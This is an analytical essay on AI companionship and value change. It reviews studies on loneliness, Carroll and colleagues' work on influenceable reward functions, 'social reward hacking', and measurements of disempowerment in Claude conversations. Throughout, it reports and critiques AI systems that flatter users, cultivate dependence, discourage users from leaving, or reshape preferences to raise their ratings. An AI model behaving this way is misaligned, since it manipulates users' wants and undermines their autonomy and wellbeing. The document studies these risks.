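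The smoker in THE COACH asked a chatbot to work on his pride and fears, so he can hardly complain when it does, but some ways of doing this are better than others. "You told your son you would stop" is a fair reproach if he did, because it reminds him of a promise to a real person. "I'm so disappointed in you" is worse, because the chatbot probably isn't disappointed. Even if the smoker knows that, the line makes him answer to a program when he should answer to himself and his son.

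We can also judge emotional appeals by Robert Noggle's standard that emotions should fit the situation. A smoker has reason to fear lung cancer and to be proud after a month without cigarettes. Encouragement after a slip is also fitting, because many people who quit for good have failed before, and a smoker who thinks he is hopeless may stop trying.

A coach that is too gentle could fail him as badly as one that is too harsh. Suppose he writes one evening that he feels miserable and that one cigarette a day surely does no harm. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, the warm models did especially badly when users expressed both sadness and a false belief, as he does here. A good coach would say that it is sorry he is having a hard night and that he is wrong about the cigarette. If it agrees with him because users like agreement, it is no longer doing what he asked.

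## What a relationship with an AI can and cannot be

People who talk to the same AI every night for months often say that they have a relationship with it. Critics make three complaints. The relationship may be defective, because it lacks something that friendship or love requires. It may displace human relationships, by taking time people would have given them or making people feel less need for them. It may also change what people expect of each other. Any of these complaints can be true without the others. For example, a friendship with an AI could be a poor one without costing the user any human friends, or a user could keep all her friends but lose patience with them. To decide whether the relationship is defective, we need an account of what friendship or love requires. The other two complaints are about effects on users, which researchers have begun to measure.

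### What friendship and love require

Aristotle remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody calls a taste for wine friendship. The wine doesn't like the drinker back, and he wishes it well only in that he hopes it will keep. Friends wish each other well for the other's own sake. People dispute whether an AI companion can have this concern, because nobody knows whether a model wants anything. It can act as a concerned friend would, for instance by urging a user to show a doctor the lump on her neck. But a friend's concern also gives some assurance about how the friend will behave next year, while a company can train next year's model to behave differently.

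Aristotle also thought that goodwill becomes friendship only when the other person returns it. A forum post titled *Human-AI relationality is already here* argues that exchanges with language models are "inherently reciprocal", because what people put in affects what comes out. AI companions do respond to their users in that sense, as a piano responds to its player, but friends also do each other favours, such as feeding a cat or driving someone to the airport. A user can do little for an AI, since we know of nothing it needs. Parents also get little back from a newborn baby, and nobody thinks their love is defective, but they can look after the baby and make its life go better. As far as anyone can tell, a user can't do that for a companion app.

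Friends have a past together as well. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that a shared history is part of our reason for loving someone, which helps explain why a husband shouldn't trade his wife for an equally charming stranger. An AI companion with a memory comes closest to meeting this condition, since the user did have those conversations and the app can refer to them. But the conversations usually leave the model unchanged, and when the company switches to a new model, that model continues the friendship from records of conversations it took no part in.

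People disagree about whether an AI companion shares a history with its user or merely has access to it. *'My Dataset of Love'* (Wang, Pang and Hui, 2025) reports interviews with 12 people in relationships with AI. One of them believes that her partner, Warm, has a soul and remains himself even when his model changes. In her view, the history belongs to Warm, and the model is only his body.

David Velleman, in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), describes love as letting down our emotional defences against another person, which leaves us vulnerable to being hurt by them. The user of a companion app is vulnerable in this way, but the AI probably isn't. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), point out that users can't punish an assistant with disappointment, anger or a loss of trust, as they can a person. A friend who lets you down risks losing you, which gives her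 a reason to apologise and makes her apology easier to believe.

A friend is free to refuse us or to leave. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that a lover doesn't want to possess an automaton, because he wants someone to love him freely. AI companions sometimes refuse requests, and some even act out a break-up, but they answer again when the user opens the app. Upbringing may shape a person's loyalty much as training shapes a model's, but no one sells a friend's upbringing as part of a subscription, and the friend can still leave. AI companions lack this freedom, and those that resist being left also make it harder for the user to leave.

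An AI companion therefore falls short of friendship in the full sense, but the relationship can still have value. Aristotle recognised lesser friendships based on usefulness or pleasure, and people also take comfort in dogs and diaries. The companion's shortcomings matter most when a user relies on it for something it can't provide. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI. One woman had dreaded that the platform would take her partner away, and the companion had told her, "As you exist, so do I commit myself." Only the company, which had made no such promise, could ensure that the companion remained available.

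### Benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care

Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set a lower standard than friendship. They use four values from human relationships to decide which relationships with AI assistants are inappropriate. They assume that the assistant isn't conscious, so their analysis doesn't depend on it having anything to gain.

On one view, a relationship should benefit the person in it. It needn't do so every day, but if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, that is a reason to think it inappropriate. An assistant can fail this test by insulting a user who has just confided in it, or by giving bad advice about which berries are safe to eat.

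A relationship should also leave room for flourishing, by which Manzini and colleagues mean personal growth. They separate this from benefit because something can please a person and still keep him from becoming who he wants to be. A companion that always agrees with its user, for example, gives him no reason to reconsider anything. They don't insist that everyone use an assistant for self-improvement, but they worry that developers who train only on immediate preferences will never build one that could help people grow.

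Autonomy means acting on motives that are one's own. Manzini and colleagues borrow the standard conditions for consent from medical ethics: the person must be capable of deciding, decide voluntarily and know the relevant facts. Emotional dependence threatens autonomy because someone who can't bear to lose an assistant may agree to things she would otherwise refuse, such as handing over more private data. They recommend that developers never try to create such dependence, for example by having the assistant tell users it missed them. They consider this especially important for vulnerable people, including the recently bereaved.

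Care, in their sense, is a commitment to meet another's needs. They assume that an assistant can't make that commitment, so they apply the requirement to its developer. They imagine a visually impaired man who turns down a place on an assistance programme because his AI already helps him get around the city. If the company later drops the feature, he is stranded. People can depend on an AI companion for company in a similar way. When the company behind Replika removed some features in early 2023, users said their partners seemed to have had a lobotomy. A developer that lets people become this dependent should reduce the harm if it has to end the service.

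This framework lets us criticise a company without settling what its model feels. But the four values can conflict, and Manzini and colleagues don't rank them. Regular reminders that an AI can't replace people might help a user make an informed choice but spoil the comfort he came for. They acknowledge that a relationship that is good for the user may still be inappropriate because of its effect on others, such as children he neglects. They add that some people want an AI because it isn't like a human, so the values of human relationships may not all apply.

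### Short-term relief from loneliness

Experiments can partly answer whether these relationships benefit people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) compared how lonely people felt before and after a single session of talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching videos online or doing nothing. The AI relieved loneliness about as much as another person did, and more than the videos. Since this was an experiment, the loneliness that leads people to companion apps in ordinary life can't explain the difference. People also got more relief from the AI than they expected.

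Another experiment with a comparison group found that a companion kept reducing loneliness throughout a week of use. De Freitas and colleagues also compared an empathetic companion with an assistant without empathy and a chatbot that could do only simple tasks. They concluded that companions help mainly by making people feel heard. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because experimenters can control which chatbot someone talks to but not whether that person feels heard.

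A longer trial gave a less favourable result. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each of them texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, students in both texting groups felt less negative straight after a chat, but with the chatbot these improvements didn't lead to less loneliness.

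The two sets of results are compatible, because a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without changing how lonely he feels in general. The students' situation also favoured human company. A new student who texts another may later meet her for coffee, and even if they never meet, he has learned that someone nearby is willing to talk to him. The trial is therefore better evidence about people who have potential friends around them than about people who have none.

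### What happens over four weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a larger trial they ran at the MIT Media Lab with researchers from OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

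On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but also socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year might be responsible.

The comparisons between the assigned groups are better evidence of cause. People who used either voice ended up a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who used text. Those who discussed personal matters ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent. The differences were tiny, with coefficients for loneliness of at most 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. The analysis also adjusted for how long people talked, but people talked longer with the voices. Adjusting for something that the assigned condition changed may mean the groups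 being compared are no longer alike.

In the trial's best-known result, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is a correlation, because participants chose how much to talk beyond the minimum. The analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start, but a man whose girlfriend left him in the second week might have become lonelier and then talked to ChatGPT more. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so we can learn little from the trial about people who spend their evenings with an AI companion.

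*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly what happens when an AI behaves like a friend. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or confiding in the user.

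They did this by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity, as Yang and colleagues did with sycophancy. If h is the model's activity at some point in its calculations and v is the pattern for relationship-seeking, steering replaces h with

h + λv

where λ is a number the researchers choose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at λ = 1 it is very warm and sociable, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. This let them give people different doses of the same behaviour, as in a drug trial, and users couldn't easily undo it by asking the model to act differently. They estimated that a typical model released in 2025 behaves as if λ were about 0.3.

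Participants at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging. Averaged over the month, people with relationship-seeking versions still reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. At the end of the study, their wish for future AI companionship was also about 6 points stronger. Most of these effects peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, around λ = 0.5, and people found the warmest version off-putting.

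Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists also see in addiction. They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their liking for the AI fell while their sadness at parting from it rose. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether each of two measures rose or fell, and random changes would have put about a quarter of them in this group. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if they also discussed emotional topics.

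The relationship-seeking versions slightly improved people's mood after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The likely range for the effect on emotional health was within 0.05 standard deviations of zero, so the trial would probably have detected even a small effect.

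Because people were randomly assigned a warmer or colder AI, these results show the effects of that difference. They don't show that talking to an AI has no effect, because both groups talked to one. To address that, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial with 1,506 people who had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later. Compared with them, people who had discussed emotional matters for a month were no better off, while people who had discussed political topics such as housing policy had better emotional health. This comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials, but it does suggest that talking to an AI about feelings every day isn't necessarily better for people than talking to it about politics.

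### Confiding in a companion

These trials gave a chatbot to people who may not have wanted one. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had chosen to use Character.AI. Of these, 237 also shared their chats, a total of 464,687 messages. Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

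People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, with a coefficient of −0.48. The link was weaker but still present when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions or from their chats. By the main-purpose measure, the link was also stronger among people who used chatbots more intensively and among those more willing to confide in them. Confiding in other people, by contrast, usually goes with higher well-being. In an article from Stanford University (2026), Zhang and Zhao suggest that this may be partly because chatbots have no secrets of their own to share in return, and Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack".

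Loneliness could explain all of this. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, and they say they can't tell whether companionship lowers well-being or low well-being leads people to seek companionship. Their measure of well-being adds to the problem because it averages six answers, three of which are about loneliness, social support and belonging. People who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely will therefore score lower whatever the chatbot does. The result about confiding has a similar explanation, because people in trouble have more to confide. Suicidal thoughts came up in 18% of the highly revealing conversations, and most of those users were probably already struggling before they mentioned them. The confiding result was also not statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions.

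Zhang and colleagues also asked how many friends and relatives people could talk to about private matters. People with fewer were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and tended to have lower well-being. The gap in well-being between people with few confidants and people with many was no smaller among those who used chatbots as companions, as it should have been if chatbots made up for missing friends. That counts against the hope that companion chatbots can replace a social circle, but it is a correlation and doesn't show how the same people would have fared without the app.

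### Whether AI takes the place of people

Displacement would mean that people see their friends less because of an AI. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) reports that one in five teenagers say they spend at least as much time with AI companions as with human friends. This does not by itself show displacement, because some of that time may previously have gone to video games, and some of those teenagers may have had few friends to begin with.

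Experiments provide only indirect evidence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer AI didn't reduce social health, but the trial lasted only four weeks, and ten minutes a day with an AI leaves plenty of time for friends. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes studies suggesting that chatbots could begin to displace friends by making people feel better, which gives them less reason to call a friend. The participants in those studies were students responding to imagined situations, so the results show only what they thought they would do.

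Users of AI companions describe both benefits and harms. *Mental health impacts of AI companions* (2026) combined an analysis of what users wrote online with 18 interviews. Users wrote more about grief and about other people, which might mean they were opening up, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. In the interviews, some described rehearsing difficult conversations with the AI, while others came to rely on it too much or withdrew from people.

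Pang and colleagues explain this variety by proposing that an AI partner amplifies whatever emotional state the user is already in, so that a hopeful person grows more confident and a despairing one sinks further. This is plausible, because a companion that follows the user's lead has no moods or news of its own to change how he feels. But the proposal is too easy to confirm afterwards, because any outcome will fit some description of how the person felt before. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's emotional states first, predict who will benefit, and then check the predictions.

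Even when a chatbot displaces a human relationship, it isn't always a loss. A woman who stops seeing a friend who belittles her may be better off with a chatbot for a while.

### What people come to expect of each other

An AI companion might make someone enjoy his friends less, even if he sees them as often as before. Manzini and colleagues quote a Replika user who prefers her AI because it comes without a family, an ego or other people's baggage: "I'm in control, and I can do what I want." They worry that people who get used to this will expect human relationships to be equally free of friction. Consistent with that worry, the American Institute for Boys and Men reports that half of young men find AI romantic companions easier to talk to.

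However, finding an AI easier to deal with doesn't mean having less patience with other people. To show a loss of patience, researchers would need to follow users and ask their partners whether anything had changed. None of the trials by De Freitas, Fang, Kirk and their colleagues did this. Kirk and colleagues showed that a relationship-seeking AI changes what people expect of AI, moving their view of it 14 points toward "friend" on a 100-point scale from tool to friend.

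We do have users' own accounts. Some users surveyed by Zhang and colleagues worried that chatbots were changing what they wanted from real relationships. The woman whose AI partner is called Warm told Wang and colleagues, "He is my soulmate compared to my husband." We don't have her husband's account. Perhaps he is unkind and Warm showed her how a partner should treat her, as Lily said that her AI companion had taught her to love again. Or he may be an ordinary tired man who can't compete with a partner that never needs anything.

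A woman who learns from an AI to expect that a partner won't sneer at her has gained something, because this is a higher standard that people can meet. But if she learns to expect a partner who is never tired, busy or worried about himself, nobody will be able to satisfy her. She would also get less practice at looking after someone else, which an AI doesn't require. Whether couples and friends need protection from this is partly a legal question, and so is whether the law should recognise an AI as a partner.

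### The widower's alternatives

The old man in THE WIDOWER has no human company within reach. His relationship with the AI lacks much of what Aristotle or Sartre would have asked for, which would be a reason to prefer a human friend if he could choose one, but not to prefer having no one to talk to at all.

Compared with no company, the AI is probably good for him. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a conversation will relieve his loneliness that evening, but not that the relief will accumulate. The longer studies found little lasting benefit on average, but none looked specifically at isolated widowers like him, and we already know that he is happier. The correlations in the Character.AI survey are weak grounds for taking the AI away, because the people surveyed may have been lonely before they started using it.

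Human company would probably be better, as the students' trial suggests. A person could also notice that he has lost weight, or need his help with a crossword. He lacks company because of his circumstances, though, and someone might be able to change them. De Freitas and colleagues cite a study in which trained callers rang people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week. After four weeks those people were less lonely. Callers don't have to live nearby. If his council could offer such a service, it shouldn't treat the AI as a reason not to.

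The best system for him might keep him company and also try to help him reconnect with people. PsyPost mentions a proposal for chatbots to encourage users to socialise offline after emotional conversations. When the widower talks about the men he used to work with, such an AI could offer to help him find their addresses or write to one of them. It could tell him about the telephone service and ask again in a few months if he says no. It should keep him company whether or not he tries, because he may be frail or not want to, and then the suggestions would only remind him of what he has lost.

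A company that earns more the longer he talks to the AI has a reason not to build this system. It could also have the AI make the suggestions but undermine them, for instance by saying how much it will miss him while he is out. Manzini and colleagues' recommendations rule this out, particularly for someone recently bereaved. Under their requirement of care, the company should also warn him well before it closes the service or changes the AI's character, and help him find other companionship before it does.

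## Which changes in values are a person's own

Using a product for a while can change what people want. In the four-week trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, people who talked to a relationship-seeking model ended up with a stronger wish for AI companionship than people who talked to a colder one. We can't judge such a change by whether people are more satisfied afterwards, because satisfaction depends on what they want, and the system can alter that too.

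### Why satisfied preferences prove little

Suppose a man rates each ordinary day with an assistant at 2, so ten days give a total of 20. The system could instead spend the first day cultivating a taste for its company, perhaps by being charming when he wanted to get on with his work. He rates that day at 1. After that he enjoys its company so much that he rates each of the other nine days at 3, and the total is

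1 + 9 × 3 = 28.

If the developer trains the system to maximise his ratings, it will learn to cultivate the taste. But on the first morning, he would have said that nine days spent enjoying a program's company were worth 0. By the standards he held then, the total is

1 + 9 × 0 = 1.

The 28 is the sum of his ratings of each day as he lives it, and the 1 is what he would have thought of the whole plan beforehand. He isn't lying or confused in either case, and more data about his ratings won't settle which total matters.

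The result also depends on how many days of scores the training counts. Over n days, leaving his tastes alone earns 2n, while cultivating the new one earns 1 + 3(n − 1), or 3n − 2. The totals are equal at two days, and cultivating the new taste earns more from the third day on. A company that trains its assistant on a month of satisfaction scores would therefore reward it for changing him, even though using a month of scores sounds more responsible than using a single day's.

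### Eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem in a general form. Alignment methods usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores what happens by how much she wants it. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on her state of mind, written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. If R is the score, the first total in the example is the sum over all days t of

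R(day t, judged by θ on day t),

and the second is the sum of

R(day t, judged by θ on the first day).

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100. A system that maximises the first kind of sum over more than two steps will always convert him. They also prove a result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first. If he can be happier on average after the change than before it, changing him becomes the best policy once the system plans far enough ahead. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait scores well immediately and loses the user's trust later.

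Judging everything by the original self also has problems. A therapy chatbot that served only a patient's initial views would encourage the unhealthy thinking he came with. This standard can also make someone miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he will hate the life if an AI motivates him to become one. The Derek who had the ambition would still score that life highly, so by this standard the AI should keep him writing.

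They compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should aim for.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The self living through each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The self at the end | Any influence that ends in approval counts as a success |
| The self at the start | Early views become fixed, or the person ends up miserable |
| The selves the person would have had without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that course, and may still influence people badly |
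| The self at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how preferences develop | There may be almost nothing the system is allowed to do |
| The self at each moment, with no planning ahead | The system is less capable, and quick tricks still pay |
| One self that somebody picks as the right one | Somebody has to pick, and serving that self may still change the person |
| Every self the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |

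Carroll and colleagues find that every definition either risks influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each definition can fail but not how often real systems fail that way. The examples also assume that the system knows exactly what each self wants, so the problem would remain even if real systems didn't have to guess people's preferences.

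The last definition gives a sensible answer for the man with the assistant. By his original standards, cultivating the taste would reduce the total from 20 to 1, so the assistant is not allowed to do it. But the same numbers could describe a piano teacher and a boy who had thought music was worthless, finds the first lesson dull, and then comes to love playing. The totals are again 28 and 1, but this time most people would go by the 28. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story can be changed so that the influence seems welcome while the mathematics stays the same. The difference between the assistant and the teacher must therefore lie in something the ratings leave out, such as how the change came about or what the taste is for.

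### Four tests of a legitimate change

The simplest test is prior consent. The smoker in THE COACH asked for help to stop wanting cigarettes, so when he stops wanting them, the change is his own. The man with the assistant never asked to become fonder of it, so that change fails the test. But many good changes would also fail, because nobody saw them coming. A Cardiff University blog post, *choosing for changing selves i*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to become a parent, who may expect her values to change if she does. Should she decide by the values she has now or the ones she will have later? A woman who can't imagine loving a baby can hardly give informed consent to loving one, but nobody thinks a mother's love is less her own for that reason.

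Prior consent can also give too much power to an earlier self. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some. Her first request may have been wise, but it isn't obvious that it should bind her forever.

Later endorsement is a better test for parenthood, since most parents are glad they changed. But Bob is also glad he changed, which is a problem for the test. An influence that changes what someone approves of can produce its own approval. This is why the man with the assistant would endorse his new evenings.

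Adaptive preferences are also a problem for this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes them as choices and preferences that people unconsciously fit to oppressive conditions. For example, a girl whose family won't send her to school may come to feel that she never wanted to go. Something similar can happen without an oppressor. The old man in THE WIDOWER might decide after a few years that he never much liked people. We don't need to talk him out of it, but his council shouldn't treat it as proof that he wants no visitors.

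A stricter test, similar to the disclosure test for product features, asks whether someone would endorse the change in his values if he knew what had caused it. Suppose the company told the man with the assistant, "We had it charm you on the first day because people who enjoy its company give higher ratings." If he were appalled, we would have good reason to say the new taste was imposed on him. But the test doesn't work if the influence has also changed how a person judges influences. A cult member may know that the leaders kept her awake for days to make her receptive and still be grateful, because they taught her that exhaustion brings wisdom. The girl who missed school may grow up knowing exactly why she stopped wanting to go and still think her family was right.

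The test can also reject changes that are a person's own. A man may be embarrassed to learn that he started going to church only to impress a woman, even though his faith could be sincere twenty years later.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how the values changed, not by whether the new values are good. She suggests asking how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The change is clearly legitimate if someone suspects they are missing something in jazz and listens to it for weeks until they love it. It is illegitimate if a cult conditions them to love jazz. If a recommendation system keeps playing a man videos about jazz until he is obsessed, the case is in between,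 since he could have stopped watching but never set out to change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accounts of autonomy "procedural" if they look at how people come to hold their values rather than at what those values are.

Ammann offers this as a starting point, and it has counterexamples too. A woman who nearly dies in an accident may care less about money afterwards. She didn't direct that change and couldn't have stopped it, but it would be odd to say her new values aren't hers. Conversely, a lonely man could freely choose an app's company each evening, and be able to stop at any time, while slowly losing interest in people because he has given up on meeting any.

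None of these tests is enough alone, but they can correct each other. If a person couldn't direct or stop the process that changed their values, that is a reason to look more closely. The best evidence available is then how they react when they learn what caused the change, especially if they have had some time away from the influence. A cult member who still defends the cult after six months at her sister's house gives better evidence that her values are her own than one who defends it at a meeting.

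### Socioaffective alignment

Much alignment research treats people's goals as fixed and tries to make systems serve them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that this breaks down when users feel they are in a relationship with a system. Developers need to know what a user wants and whether he thinks he is getting it, and a relationship can change both. A man who has grown fond of an assistant may want more of its company and forgive more of its mistakes. Kirk and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and emotional life influence each other.

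Kirk and colleagues call the main danger "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, an AI uses friendliness and other social cues to change what users want or perceive, which earns it longer conversations or better ratings but harms users' long-term well-being. Sycophancy can be one form of it. Kirk and colleagues think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. They quote a blogger who wrote, "I never thought I could be so easily emotionally hijacked," after unexpectedly falling in love with a chatbot.

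Kirk and colleagues describe the resulting conflicts as dilemmas within one person. A companion can give its user what he wants now, or challenge him for the sake of what he wants to become. He wants to make his own choices, but the system he consults keeps influencing what he would choose. He may also enjoy its company but still need other people's. The researchers connect these dilemmas with competence, autonomy and relatedness, three needs that some psychologists regard as basic to well-being.

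Unlike the man's ratings, these needs provide a standard that doesn't depend on the user's current wishes. If his new taste for the assistant left him without friends, it would be bad for him even at 3 a day. But adopting that standard means picking one judge as the right one, as in the seventh row of the table, and a contented hermit could ask why a psychologist's list should overrule him. The need for autonomy also brings back the original question, because Kirk and colleagues describe it as making choices that are authentically our own, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell legitimate changes in preferences from undue influence.

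### Is there an authentic self to protect?

Some philosophers would object that the idea of a person's own values assumes a self that never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on the Self* describes how feminists have challenged the picture of the self as a free, rational chooser and presented the self as relational. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) applies this view to AI, and argues that our preferences come out of our relationships and don't exist before them. If so, it is unclear why the man's standards on the first morning should have more authority than the tastes he acquired from the assistant.

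One reply is that we can tell one kind of influence from another without having an untouched self. A woman who got her conscience from her grandmother can still object when a salesman exploits it. Schiller and colleagues themselves say that relationships don't all shape us in the same way or do us equal good. The tests in the previous part only require that a person can look back at a change using the values she has, and some of those values will usually come from outside the influence she is judging. The reply is weaker for someone whose companion has been her main source of opinions for years, because she has fewer outside values to judge its influence by.

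The objection does rule out arguing that a taste is alien to someone just because a machine helped to produce it. Schiller and colleagues recall the story in Plato's *Phaedrus* of King Thamus, who feared that writing would give people reminders instead of memory, but few people now think that books have estranged them from themselves.

Schiller and colleagues worry more specifically that AI assistants "intercept" people's initiatives by predicting them. If an assistant books a restaurant before a man has wondered what he would like to eat, his preference may form around the booking. They also point out that a human secretary has her own life and point of view, while an AI assistant acts only within its user's. This may matter because we recognize that a suggestion came from someone else partly by that person's separate point of view. Their argument is conceptual, and they treat the effects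 on the self as an open question.

Making autonomy depend too heavily on good relationships is also risky. Serene Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that theories on which people are autonomous only under decent social conditions have perverse results when we use them to limit paternalism, because people in the worst conditions would have the least claim to decide for themselves. The widower could lose his say over his own evenings because he is isolated.

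### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for lost autonomy in real conversations with Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, and her actions are misaligned with her values. An exchange disempowers her if it moves her in any of these directions. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a development that would destroy a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting jobs ahead of nature when she doesn't really believe jobs matter more, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

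Losing a skill doesn't by itself make someone worse at acting on her values, for example if she can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Neither does deferring to others, as patients do with doctors.

Someone's authentic values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that make such distortion possible. For values and actions, the main feature was users handing over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

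Severe potential was rare. For distorted beliefs, it appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In Anthropic's summary of the research, the figures were about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot resembling Claude, with 100 million conversations a day, would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorting beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (nearer 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary), compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

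Sharma and colleagues point out that every doctor has the potential to disempower her patients, and whether she does depends on how she uses it. They therefore also searched for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message he had sent. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%, but none of distorted value judgements. The true rates may be higher, because a man whose girlfriend leaves him over a message Claude wrote may never go back and tell Claude.

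The ratings could be wrong in either direction. The developer's own model did the rating, and it may miss the same problems as the models it was rating. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of those given by human raters, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Rating errors matter most for rare events. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would exceed 0.076%. The comparison between topics is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

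People mostly entered these exchanges willingly. They asked questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and Claude answered when it could have helped them work out what they thought. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had above-baseline approval rates for all three kinds. Approval fell below the baseline when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but stayed above it when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs. Like Bob, the users who adopted false beliefs seem to have endorsed the influence because it worked.

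These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and each covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the part that worried the researchers. In the same sample, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may only reflect a change in who gives ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a program that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, using 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. So training on such scores may not create the problem, but it can't be relied on to remove it.

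The definition can miss slow changes in a person's values. It compares what she does with her current values, so if a companion gradually changed those values, she could act on the new ones and seem fully empowered. The man who rates his evenings at 3 might show no sign of trouble in any single conversation.

### The drafted messages

In THE DRAFTED MESSAGES, a woman lets an assistant write everything she sends her partner. Sharma and colleagues found a more extreme version, in which users asked for complete romantic messages dozens of times in one conversation. Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. Some people who sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

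The woman has no such regret. She would probably count as having moderate potential for distorted actions because she regularly hands over something important, but nothing suggests she is acting against her values. She chose the arrangement, knows who writes the messages, agrees with them and can stop whenever she likes. As far as we can tell, she passes all four tests.

It is easy to agree with a kind message that someone else has written. This matters little for birthday wishes, since people have long bought cards with printed verses. Apologies are different, because working out what you are sorry for is part of apologising. Suppose a woman forgets her partner's mother's birthday, and an AI assistant drafts an apology to him saying she has been overwhelmed at work. The explanation sounds plausible, so she sends it, and by evening she believes it. If she actually resents his mother, the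 message has given her a false belief about herself, and the couple will have the same quarrel next year.

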